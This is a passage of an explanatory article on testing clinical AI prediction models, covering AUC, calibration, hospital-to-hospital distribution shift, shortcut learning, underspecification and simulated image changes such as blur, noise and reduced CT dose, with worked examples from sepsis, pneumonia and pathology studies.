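# Testing clinical AI under simulated conditions: performance ranges, model choice and the limits of safe use

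## How clinical AI models are scored, and what differs between hospitals

Clinical AI models use a patient's images or records to estimate how likely the patient is to have or develop a disease. Developers usually test a model on one collection of patients and publish one score. But hospitals differ in their scanners, laboratories, patients and working habits, so a model that does well on one collection may do worse elsewhere. Testing under simulated conditions looks for this weakness before a hospital relies on the model. Testers take data from patients with known diagnoses, alter it to approximate what another scanner or laboratory would have produced, run the model again on the altered data and report how much the score changes.

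### From patient data to a decision

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) uses the term clinical prediction model for anything that estimates a person's risk of some outcome from several characteristics, such as age, symptoms or blood pressure. Diagnostic models deal with a disease that may already be present, while prognostic models deal with an event that may happen later. Researchers have built more than 600 prognostic models for covid-19 alone, but very few clinical prediction models reach routine practice. In an AI model, a learning algorithm finds the link between characteristics and outcome from past examples, and the input can be raw data such as the pixels of an X-ray.

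Google's breast screening system, a model of this sort, takes the four standard X-ray images of a screening visit, computes a cancer score, and recommends recalling the woman for further examination if the score is high enough. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested it on the mammograms of 115,973 women from five British screening services.

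Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, built the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) lists its inputs from the patient record as age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments, medication, procedures and earlier use of care. Every 15 minutes, the model turns these into a number from 0 to 100 for each adult in the hospital. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports Epic's figure of 731 hospitals using the model in August 2025.

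### Thresholds, sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Both models produce a score, and someone has to choose the decision threshold, the score at which the hospital acts. Patients at or above the threshold are flagged as positive, and the rest count as negative. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag.

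In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) applied ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, to 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour and 460 a benign one. At a threshold of 10%, the model flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours, a sensitivity of 0.95, and correctly left 296 of the 460 benign ones unflagged, a specificity of 0.64. The threshold is low because missing a cancer does far more harm than an unnecessarily extensive operation. Using it means accepting up to nine such operations for each cancer treated properly. A higher threshold would spare more women with benign tumours an unnecessarily extensive operation, but it would also miss more cancers.

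Sensitivity also depends on what counts as disease. Kelly and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 0.541 for Google's mammography system when they counted every cancer found within 39 months of the screening visit, including many that no reader had seen at the time. The first human reader scored 0.437 on the same standard. The system's sensitivity was 0.913 when the researchers counted only the cancers that screening itself had found.

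Sensitivity and specificity both change with the threshold, so researchers want a single measure that does not depend on it. They usually use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The curve plots sensitivity against one minus specificity at every possible threshold, and the area under it is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it. The AUC is 0.5 for a model that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect model.

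We can work out an AUC by hand. In an imaginary group of six patients, the three with the disease have scores of 80, 60 and 40, and the three healthy ones have scores of 70, 35 and 20. We pair every diseased patient with every healthy one and check whether the diseased patient has the higher score.

| | Healthy, 70 | Healthy, 35 | Healthy, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diseased, 80** | yes | yes | yes |
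| **Diseased, 60** | no | yes | yes |
| **Diseased, 40** | no | yes | yes |

Seven of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. A tie would count as half a correctly ordered pair. For ADNEX, the same calculation uses 434 × 460 = 199,640 pairs and gives an AUC of 0.91.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same when a shift in scores changes which patients are flagged. Suppose a new scanner adds 20 points to everyone's score. No pair changes order, so the AUC stays at 0.78. But a hospital with a threshold of 50 now flags five of the six patients instead of three. Sensitivity rises from 2/3 to 1, and specificity falls from 2/3 to 1/3. Kelly and colleagues saw a similar effect when they ran the mammography system silently at two London services, using a threshold chosen on older images. The system would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of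 women, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. Its AUC, calculated breast by breast, was 0.98, the same as in the older data, but the researchers had to reset the threshold.

The toy scanner destroys calibration. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. Among patients to whom it gives a 20% risk, about 20% should have the disease. ADNEX ranked the women well by risk, but they had 23% more malignant tumours than the sum of its probabilities. Some scores are not meant as probabilities. Dutta and colleagues point out that a sepsis score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

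### Test data and the margin of error

A model's training set is the group of patients it learns from. Testing the model on those same patients inflates its score, because a flexible model also learns chance patterns in their data that other patients don't share. Collins and colleagues show how large this effect can be with a model that predicts death after injury. The model had an AUC of 0.815 when they built it on all 20,207 patients in a clinical trial. When they built it on small samples and scored it on the same samples, the AUC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1.

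Developers therefore commonly hold out some patients as a test set and score the finished model on them. Collins and colleagues object that this wastes data when there are few patients and adds little when there are very many. They also consider it a misnomer to call the test patients independent, because they come from the same source as the patients used to develop the model. External validation tests the finished model on data from a hospital or collection that was not used in its development. Scores often drop at this step. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports that the first version of Epic's sepsis model had a pooled AUC of 0.65 in outside studies, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own.

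Any such score also depends on which patients were in the test set. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. A common way to calculate one is the bootstrap. A computer draws 894 women at random from the 894 in the ADNEX data, returning each one to the pool before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the AUC for this new sample and repeats the process 1,000 times. The interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of the results, here 0.89 to 0.93.

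The bootstrap resamples only the patients researchers already have, so its interval reflects only chance variation within that one source of patients. Wong and colleagues tested the newer sepsis model at four American health systems and found an AUC of 0.82 (interval 0.81 to 0.83) in Michigan and 0.92 (0.92 to 0.93) at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Both intervals are very narrow, but no one could have predicted one health system's result from the other's interval.

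### What changes from one hospital to the next

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) name the main sources: the mix of patients, how staff collect data, local information systems, workflow, clinicians' behaviour and changing standards of care. For testing, it helps to sort these sources by how they change the data.

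The simplest case is a change in the inputs, where the same patient would yield different data. Pathologists stain thin slices of tissue with two dyes, hematoxylin and eosin, before examining or scanning them. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* (Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues, 2026) traces differences in the resulting colour to staining protocols, reagent concentrations, batches, scanners and tissue processing, which vary within laboratories as well as between them. Inputs also vary in mammography. In the British data, the Google system recalled 10.9% of women whose images came from a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those whose images came from an older one. These were different women, so the machine may not account for the whole gap. A software upgrade allows a cleaner comparison, and *Impact of Different Mammography Systems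 on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) reports that recall rates for another screening algorithm roughly tripled after one.

Disease frequency also varies between hospitals. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, between 2.2% and 7.1% of hospital encounters involved sepsis. A difference in frequency alone does not change sensitivity, specificity or AUC, but it does change the probability that a patient who tests positive has the disease. In a group where nearly half the women had cancer, 72% of those ADNEX flagged had it. With the same sensitivity and specificity in a clinic where only one tumour in ten was malignant, the figure would be about 23%.

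In practice, disease frequency seldom changes on its own, because places with more disease also tend to have sicker patients without it. Dutta and colleagues found sepsis in 18.2% of emergency patients triaged as most urgent, with an AUC of 0.74. Among less urgent patients, 0.1% had sepsis and the AUC was 0.95. The AUC was probably lower in the most urgent group because critically ill patients without sepsis look much like those with it.

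The link between a model's inputs and a disease can change. Once an effective drug arrives, for example, a model trained on earlier patients will overstate the danger of the condition the drug treats. Fever was a useful sign of bacterial sepsis before the covid-19 pandemic, but then large numbers of patients had fever from a virus. *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare* reports that daily sepsis alerts at one American hospital rose by 43% while true cases fell, and that the hospital withdrew the algorithm.

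Finally, a record depends on the habits of the people who fill it in. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* gives the example of new diagnosis codes introduced during the pandemic, after which models trained on the earlier codes performed worse. A model's score also depends on how the disease is defined. Dutta and colleagues tested a sepsis model on the same 198,494 encounters under three official definitions of sepsis and got AUCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85.

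Test-ordering habits can also affect a model's score, though less obviously. A doctor who orders a lactate test often suspects sepsis already, so a model that has access to the order or its result can benefit from that suspicion. When Dutta and colleagues kept only the predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUC under the most common research definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75, which suggests that the model relies heavily on clinicians. Wong and colleagues made a similar check at their four health systems and found a drop of at most 0.02. Either the dependence varies a great deal between hospitals, or the result is sensitive to how the analysts divided the data. In either case, the model receives different information at hospitals that order lactate more or less often.

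### A score with its range

Two real hospitals usually differ in several of these respects at once, which makes it hard to say why a model does worse at one of them. A simulation can change one thing and hold the patients fixed. One proposal is therefore to publish a model's score together with its range over a set of named conditions. For models that read tissue slides, Schoenpflug and colleagues report the AUC on the slides as collected, along with the gap between the highest and lowest AUC over those slides and four simulated versions, with weaker stain, stronger stain, and dye colours more alike or further apart. A reader might then see "AUC 0.88, range 0.04" instead of only the first number. The conditions need names because a small range means little if the changes were trivial. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to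 specifications*, similarly argue that testers should write down beforehand which realistic changes matter for the task, such as scans from the four largest makers of MRI machines, and test against that list. Of the more than 50 biomedical foundation models (large models pre-trained on broad data) that they examined, about 31% had no robustness test at all, and only about 6% had a test on deliberately shifted data.

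## Why a score from one test set can mislead

The argument against relying on one test score is that the score measures how a model does with one group of patients and one way of collecting data. Other hospitals differ from that setting in ways that affect the model, and models with equal scores there can behave differently elsewhere. People who trust single scores generally reply that models with good test scores usually do well elsewhere too, and that tests in more real hospitals would settle any remaining doubt.

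### The patients behind a score

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats a score on held-out patients as evidence only of average performance on future data from the same source.

The same model can score very differently depending on where the test data come from. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from both hospitals combined, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH X-rays alone.

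The pooled score is higher than the score for either hospital because 34.2% of X-rays from Mount Sinai showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% from NIH. In nearly three-quarters of the pairs used to calculate the pooled AUC, the patient with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the one without it from NIH, so a model can rank them correctly just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues got an AUC of 0.861 when they ranked the X-rays by hospital alone.

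Anyone who saw the two hospitals' scores side by side would notice that the test set was badly assembled, but a single published score hides that breakdown, and a hospital often cannot find out which patients the score came from. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, reviewed the public records of all 903 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed by the end of August 2024. They found a clinical performance study for 505 devices. Another 218 had no such study, according to their records, and the records for the other 180 did not make clear whether one existed. Of the 505 devices with a study, only 82 had a published AUC, 145 had information on men and women separately, and 117 had information on age groups. The records for 259 of the 505 did not give the study's design.

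Companies may have given the regulator more information than it published, so these figures may understate how much testing took place. They show what a hospital can learn before it buys a device. The number of cleared devices has since grown to 1,357. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), the overwhelming majority have no linked prospective study of patient outcomes.

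### Falling scores at other hospitals

Zech and colleagues mainly wanted to see how a model performs in a hospital system it wasn't trained on. They used 158,323 X-rays from three hospital systems. They split the NIH and Mount Sinai patients into fixed training and test groups, and kept all 3,807 X-rays from Indiana University's network as an outside test for the pneumonia models.

| Training data | AUC on held-out patients from the same source | AUC at the other training hospital | AUC at Indiana |
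|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai) | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH) | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

In three of the five outside comparisons, the AUC fell by more than chance would explain. The other two, both at Indiana, showed smaller falls that could be due to chance. But Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, too few to reliably detect a moderate drop. The 95% interval for the NIH model's AUC there ran from 0.644 to 0.807.

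Shortcut learning probably explains part of this. A model learns to rely on something that accompanies the disease in its training data but isn't a sign of the disease. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 X-rays from NIH and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right, but most regions of an image were enough alone to identify the hospital. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin cancer model that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they considered cancerous. In ordinary use, such a model would see lesions that nobody had marked yet.

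However, a lower AUC does not prove that a model reads the images worse. At Mount Sinai, the software that extracted diagnoses from radiologists' reports counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist had only raised it as a possibility. A model trained at NIH was therefore tested there against a looser definition of the disease, as well as on different patients and machines.

The same difficulty arises with the first version of Epic's sepsis model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the sensitivity in that study was 33% and that 12% of flagged patients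 had sepsis. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, so a shortage of data was not the cause. But Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the Michigan researchers considered imprecise. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and attributes the disagreement to different definitions of the onset of sepsis.

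A later comparison removes that dispute by using one definition of sepsis throughout. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues ran the old version silently beside the new one at four health systems. The old version has fixed coefficients, as Dutta and colleagues note, so every hospital ran the same formula. The old version's AUC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. With the formula and definition held constant, the remaining explanations are differences in the patients and in how staff treat them and record their care.

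### Hospital signatures in current pathology models

Epic released that formula in 2018, the year Zech and colleagues published their study. Pathology foundation models are larger and newer, and can be used to test whether the problem persists. Such a model turns each small square of a tissue slide, called a patch, into a long list of numbers, and simpler models use these lists to make a diagnosis. Two patches with similar lists count as neighbours.

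de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined whether neighbours tend to share a cancer type or a hospital. They took 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres, found the 50 nearest neighbours of each patch, and calculated a robustness index:

robustness index = (neighbours with the same cancer type) ÷ (neighbours from the same centre)

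Both counts are totals over all patches, and the same neighbour can count towards both. If an average patch has 30 neighbours with its own cancer type and 40 from its own centre, the index is 0.75. Only one of ten models, Virchow2, had an index above 1 (1.2). Phikon-v2 had an index of 0.74, and a simple classifier could use its features to identify the medical centre with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83%.

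The index needs to be read alongside accuracy. A model that arranged the patches at random would score about 1, ahead of nine of the ten real models, because a random neighbour in this dataset is as likely to share the centre as the cancer type. The errors are more informative. For patches given the wrong cancer type, de Jong and colleagues examined the neighbours that had outvoted the right answer. If the centre made no difference, about a fifth of these neighbours would come from the patch's own centre, since there were five centres. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

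Kömen, de Jong and colleagues developed this approach into a public benchmark, PathoROB, and published it in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part, the benchmark contains about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres and covers 28 biological classes, such as tissue and cancer types. All 20 foundation models in the study had robustness deficits, and their features predicted the hospital of origin with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it had associated the patch's hospital with healthy tissue.

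PathoROB uses a revised index on which 1 means full robustness, so its values are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 models ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and that models with more training data tended to do better (a correlation of 0.69). The differences between models also seem stable, since *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) applies an alternative measure of its own to 20 models on three benchmarks and finds nearly the same ranking on each.

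A hospital signature in a model's features does not necessarily cause wrong diagnoses, because a classifier built on those features may make little use of it. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* reports encouraging robustness for several foundation models in controlled staining and scanning experiments on soft tissue tumours, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied stains. Developers can also weaken the signature with extra training. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), this raised PathoROB's index for every model, by between 0.048 and 0.366, and brought most of them towards 0.9. But developers have to measure the signature first, and accuracy on one test set doesn't measure it.

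### Equal scores, different behaviour

Relying on the ink helped the skin cancer model score higher on its own test data, perhaps because the doctors' markings reflected things they knew about the patient that the photograph didn't show. D'Amour and colleagues argue that many failures have a cause other than flawed training data. If flawed data always led models to learn the same misleading pattern, two models trained in the same way would fail in the same way, but in practice they often fail differently.

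A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Their test scores don't show how they differ, so which one a hospital gets is a matter of luck.

A small example shows how this can happen. Imagine a hospital where every patient with pneumonia has a shadow on the X-ray and a "portable scanner" label in the corner, and where all other patients have neither. A model calculates each patient's score as

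score = a × shadow + b × label

where each feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, a and b are not negative, and a + b = 1. Whatever a and b are, every patient with pneumonia gets a 1 and everyone else gets a 0, so the AUC is always 1. One model might have a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, and another a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. No test at this hospital can separate them.

At a hospital where half of the patients with pneumonia and half of those without it have the label, the model that relies on the shadow gives patients with pneumonia a score of 0.9 or 1 and the others 0 or 0.1, so its AUC is still 1. The model that relies on the label gives patients with pneumonia 0.1 or 1 and the others 0 or 0.9. It now puts a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order, so its AUC is 0.75. At a threshold of 0.5 it flags exactly the patients with the label, which is no better than tossing a coin. This model has two adjustable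 numbers, while the network that Zech and colleagues used had almost seven million.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in realistic systems, including models for medical imaging, risk prediction from electronic health records and medical genomics. In their basic experiment, they trained one design on one dataset several times, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets a network's starting point. They checked that the copies performed equally well on held-out data, then put them through stress tests. Some tests compared subgroups of patients, some used data that differed from the training data in a specific way, such as coming from another instrument, and some altered single examples to see whether the output changed when it shouldn't. In every application, the researchers found signs that the copies' performance diverged under stress tests. If the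 new conditions had simply been harder, all the copies should have lost about the same amount of performance.

A developer could fairly reply that differences between copies matter only if they are large enough to affect patients, and that a finding across many fields doesn't show whether they are in any particular product. The original test data can't show this either, because the copies look the same on it. Still, if many models score equally well on the test set, a developer may be able to choose a steadier one without giving up accuracy, and D'Amour and colleagues saw signs that this is possible.

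A buyer who compares finished models has the same problem. In the tests by de Jong and colleagues, Phikon and its successor Phikon-v2 identified cancer types with almost identical accuracy (0.829 and 0.830), but the newer model had a lower robustness index (0.74, compared with 0.84). The two models differ in more than a random seed, so this isn't underspecification in the strict sense. Still, a hospital choosing between them on accuracy alone would not have known that the newer one was less robust.

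### How far test scores predict scores elsewhere

A single score can still help show which models will do better on other data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared a wide range of models on everyday photographs, satellite images and pictures from wildlife cameras, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. The results fell close to a line, so models that did better on familiar data usually did better on shifted data too, whatever their design, training set size or length of training.

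This is good evidence that test scores are informative beyond their source, and it justifies preferring the model with the higher score when nothing else is known. But the line describes only the order of the models, which can stay the same while all of them get much worse. The three pneumonia models kept their order at Indiana, with AUCs of 0.725, 0.756 and 0.815, but the best model's AUC had fallen by more than 0.11. Miller and colleagues also report weaker correlations for some artificial distortions of photographs and, more relevant here, for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals.

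Models that are more accurate on data like their training data can even be less accurate elsewhere. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that errors in the data, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to cause this reversal. Shortcuts can have the same effect. Clinical data often contain both errors and irrelevant features, since software may extract the diagnoses from free text, as it did at NIH and Mount Sinai, and images contain many traces of the hospital where they were taken.

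Zech and colleagues ran an experiment that produces such a reversal, although they designed it for another purpose. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from NIH and half from Mount Sinai. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but they varied how those cases were split between the hospitals. They trained a network on each group and tested it on held-out patients from both hospitals and on the Indiana X-rays.

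| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC at the two training hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the scores in the third column rise, those in the fourth fall, so anyone who chose the network with the highest test score would have chosen the one that scored lowest at Indiana. When the hospital was a stronger clue to the diagnosis, the network gained more from recognising it, but this helped less in Indiana. The intervals for the Indiana scores are wide and overlap, so their exact order could be partly due to chance. There is stronger evidence for the gap between home and Indiana scores, which exceeded chance in all four unbalanced groups and was absent in the balanced one.

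A neat line can also mislead, because it depends on which outside data the testers chose. In the portable scanner example, suppose the second hospital had put its labels on the same kind of patients as the first. The model that relied on the label would then have scored equally well at both hospitals because the same shortcut worked at each, even though its predictions would not have depended on the lungs.

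### What tests in more hospitals can and cannot settle

The natural remedy is external validation at more hospitals. Because the data are real, they contain every difference between two hospitals, including those nobody would have thought to simulate. Zech and colleagues discovered only afterwards that Mount Sinai's emergency department and its wards used X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and that the system stored the emergency images with light and dark reversed. In the 2026 sepsis study, the score at which the new model caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Finding that difference probably required data from both places.

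Real data are much less useful for explaining a failure. Wong and colleagues offer several reasons why the new sepsis model did worse at Michigan and in Oregon than at the other two health systems. More of the sepsis at those two sites began after admission, which is harder to predict than sepsis already present on arrival. Both sites were large referral centres with more complex patients. The hospitals also differed in how quickly they ran a blood count, which the model needs in the first hour. The analysis excluded 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan, compared with 9.8% at Emory, because they met the definition of sepsis in that hour without a blood count. All of these explanations are plausible, but because the four health systems differ in all these ways, comparing them cannot show how much each difference contributed.

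PathoROB has the same limitation. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) explains that its index combines the effects of staining, scanners, surgical technique and laboratory protocols. Schoenpflug and colleagues complain that evaluations in pathology rarely trace a change in performance to a specific property of the stain. A hospital can check or fix its own stain if it knows that a model fails on weakly stained slides, but it can't do much if it knows only that the model failed in another city.

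External validation can also miss a shortcut that works at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung also show a tube. Zech and colleagues point out that a model could learn to detect the tube rather than the collapsed lung. It might then do well at one hospital after another, because they all use chest tubes, but miss the collapsed lung in untreated emergency department patients, who most need the diagnosis.

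Some researchers conclude that each hospital should test a model on its own patients and keep doing so. The case for this is strong, and the new sepsis model strengthens it because Epic's customers can adjust the model to their own historical data. All four health systems in the 2026 study had done this. Each was in effect running a slightly different model, so one system's result is less informative about the others than it would be for a fixed formula. Local results also go out of date, and Windecker and colleagues argue for continuous monitoring because patients change and hospitals replace or update their equipment.

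Local validation also has weaknesses. Conditions can vary within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, 41.1% of portable X-rays from the wards showed pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of those from the emergency department, and a network could tell the two departments apart every time. A small hospital may also have too few cases for a useful estimate, as happened with the 39 from Indiana. Once a model is in use, it can affect the data used to evaluate it. Wong and colleagues warn that sepsis alerts may lead doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics, and because those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, the model can look more accurate than it is. Running a model silently before anyone sees its output avoids this, but there is little published experience. El Arab and colleagues searched the literature up to February 2026 for studies of clinical AI after development and found 18 that met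 their criteria, only some of which followed a model in live use.

Local testing also takes time and access to the model, which a hospital comparing several products may not have. Simulated tests are less realistic than tests on another hospital's data, but testers can run them in advance and apply the same changes to every product.

The original test score is still useful for choosing between versions of a model. Epic's own tests gave the second version of its sepsis model an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, higher than for the first, and the second version did perform better at all four health systems. But hospitals could not use Epic's figures to predict the AUC on their own patients or to decide which threshold to set.

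## Simulating changed images, and how well this matches real hospitals

A simulated condition is a defined change that testers apply to every image in a test set while the patients and the correct answers stay the same. Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Augment like there's no tomorrow*, call this shifted evaluation and write the change as a function. If X is the set of test images, the function f turns it into a new set f(X), and testers calculate

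change in score = score on f(X) − score on X

The model, patients and diagnoses are the same in both terms, so only f can account for a difference. This is never true when comparing two real hospitals. If f adds random noise, the score also varies slightly between random draws, so testers repeat the calculation with several draws.

If a model's AUC falls by 0.05 when software blurs the images, the blurring caused the fall. Testers need real images to find out whether a scanner that produces less sharp images would cause the same fall. The same caution applies when testers simulate changes in the strength of a tissue stain or the wording of a patient's record.

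### Four requirements

A simulated condition is useful to a hospital if the correct answers still apply, the change could occur in practice and has a single cause, and testers can vary its strength.

When a test image is altered, its recorded correct answer may no longer match what the image shows, and testers may not notice. For example, an MRI scanner can work faster by taking fewer measurements and leaving software to fill the gaps. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues, 2026) shows a brain scan with an artificial lesion at two such speeds. The lesion is visible at four times the normal speed but has vanished at eight times, although the AI-reconstructed image still looks good enough for a diagnosis. A patient with such a scan would still have the lesion, but no model could find it in the image. This result is important for deciding whether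 a hospital should rely on eightfold scans, but testers should leave the condition out when comparing models, because every model will fail it.

Whether a change is plausible depends on the type of image. Pohjonen and colleagues illustrate their method with colour inversion, which replaces each pixel value x with 255 − x, so that white becomes black. No pathology laboratory produces slides like that, so a model that fails on them may still be safe to use. But the same change can be realistic for chest X-rays, as with the reversed emergency images at Mount Sinai. Pohjonen and colleagues also defend some unrealistic tests for other reasons. For example, if a model still works on extremely compressed slides, a hospital could store its slides in much smaller files.

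Delfino and colleagues describe a study in which Jensen and colleagues compared liver CT scans that differed in both radiation dose and reconstruction software. Radiologists found 159 of 161 tumours on standard-dose scans with conventional reconstruction, but only 136 on reduced-dose scans with AI-based reconstruction. The lower dose, the AI software or both could explain the drop. Separating their effects would require testing all four combinations of dose and software, which a simulation can produce from the same patients without exposing anyone to more radiation.

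A change simulated at only one strength can easily be too weak to affect any model or too strong to be realistic. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) applied each of the simple changes they used for comparison at one fixed strength, such as a brightness factor of 1.5. They acknowledge that the right strength probably differs between changes, datasets and models. Testing several strengths would also show where a model begins to fail, which a hospital needs to know if its equipment varies.

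### Blur, noise and contrast

The easiest way to simulate changed images is with ordinary image-editing operations. In *Robustness Evaluation of a Foundation Segmentation Model Under Simulated Domain Shifts*, Basu (2026) applied ten of them to abdominal CT scans and measured how well the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose model for outlining objects, traced the spleen. The test set contained 1,051 image slices from 41 scans.

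The score was the Dice overlap between the model's outline and the correct one:

Dice = 2 × shared area ÷ (area of the model's outline + area of the correct outline)

Dice overlap ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for perfect agreement. If the two outlines each cover 100 pixels and share 90 of them, the Dice overlap is 0.9. SAM's average on the unaltered slices was 0.9145.

| Change to the image | Change in Dice overlap |
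|---|---|
| Brightness curve (gamma) 0.8 | −0.0011 |
| Contrast × 1.2 | −0.0006 |
| Contrast × 0.8 | +0.0005 |
| Resolution reduced to a quarter, then restored | +0.0007 |
| Brightness curve (gamma) 1.2 | +0.0027 |
| Mild noise | +0.0031 |
| Moderate noise | +0.0038 |
| Resolution reduced to half, then restored | +0.0057 |
| Mild blur | +0.0057 |
| Moderate blur | +0.0076 |

Eight of the ten changes raised the score, and the largest drop was about a thousandth. Basu concludes that SAM is stable under moderate differences between scanners and suggests that blurring helped because it removed fine noise.

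The table is good evidence that SAM tolerates these ten operations on this task, but weak evidence about how it handles different scanners. Basu gave SAM a box around the spleen with every image and took the box from the correct answer, so the model never had to find the organ. Basu did this deliberately to test one part of the system in isolation, and describes the result as an upper bound. The strength of the simulated changes is also a problem. Blur, for example, stands in for differences in scanner sharpness, but Basu does not tie the amount of blur to measurements from any pair of scanners. If eight out of ten changes improve a score, they are probably too mild, or of the wrong kind, to reproduce whatever makes models fail in a new hospital.

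Generic changes also tend to resemble the random alterations that developers make to images during training. Stammel and colleagues argue that a model trained on such alterations can therefore look more robust than it is. Their own networks had trained on images with random changes in colour and sharpness.

A failure under a generic change is more informative than a pass. Pohjonen and colleagues tested networks that detect prostate cancer in tissue images by altering the images with 15 generic operations and changes in stain strength. Networks trained with standard methods were very sensitive even to small changes. Others, trained with a much wider range of random alterations, kept similar scores on the altered images and on real images from other hospitals. On some of the test sets, their AUC was as much as 50 percentage points higher than the standard networks'. The generic changes in this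 study exposed a weakness that also affected performance on real data.

### Simulating a lower radiation dose

Physics-based simulation models how the equipment works, so the strength of a simulated change can correspond to a setting on a real machine, such as the radiation dose in CT. A CT scanner sends X-ray photons through the body from many angles and counts those that reach the detector, and a computer reconstructs the image from the counts. Photons arrive at random, so a count that averages N has a standard deviation of √N, and its noise relative to the signal is 1/√N. Because the number of photons is proportional to the dose, relative noise is proportional to one over the square root of the dose, and its variance to one over the dose.

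Li, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Radiation Dose to Measurement Accuracy Relationship across Multiple Metrics*, used this rule to simulate chest scans at between 1% and 75% of the full dose. If the full-dose image has noise with variance σ², an image at a fraction D of the dose should have variance σ²/D. The variances of independent noise add up, so the simulation has to supply the difference:

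variance to add = (1/D − 1) × σ²

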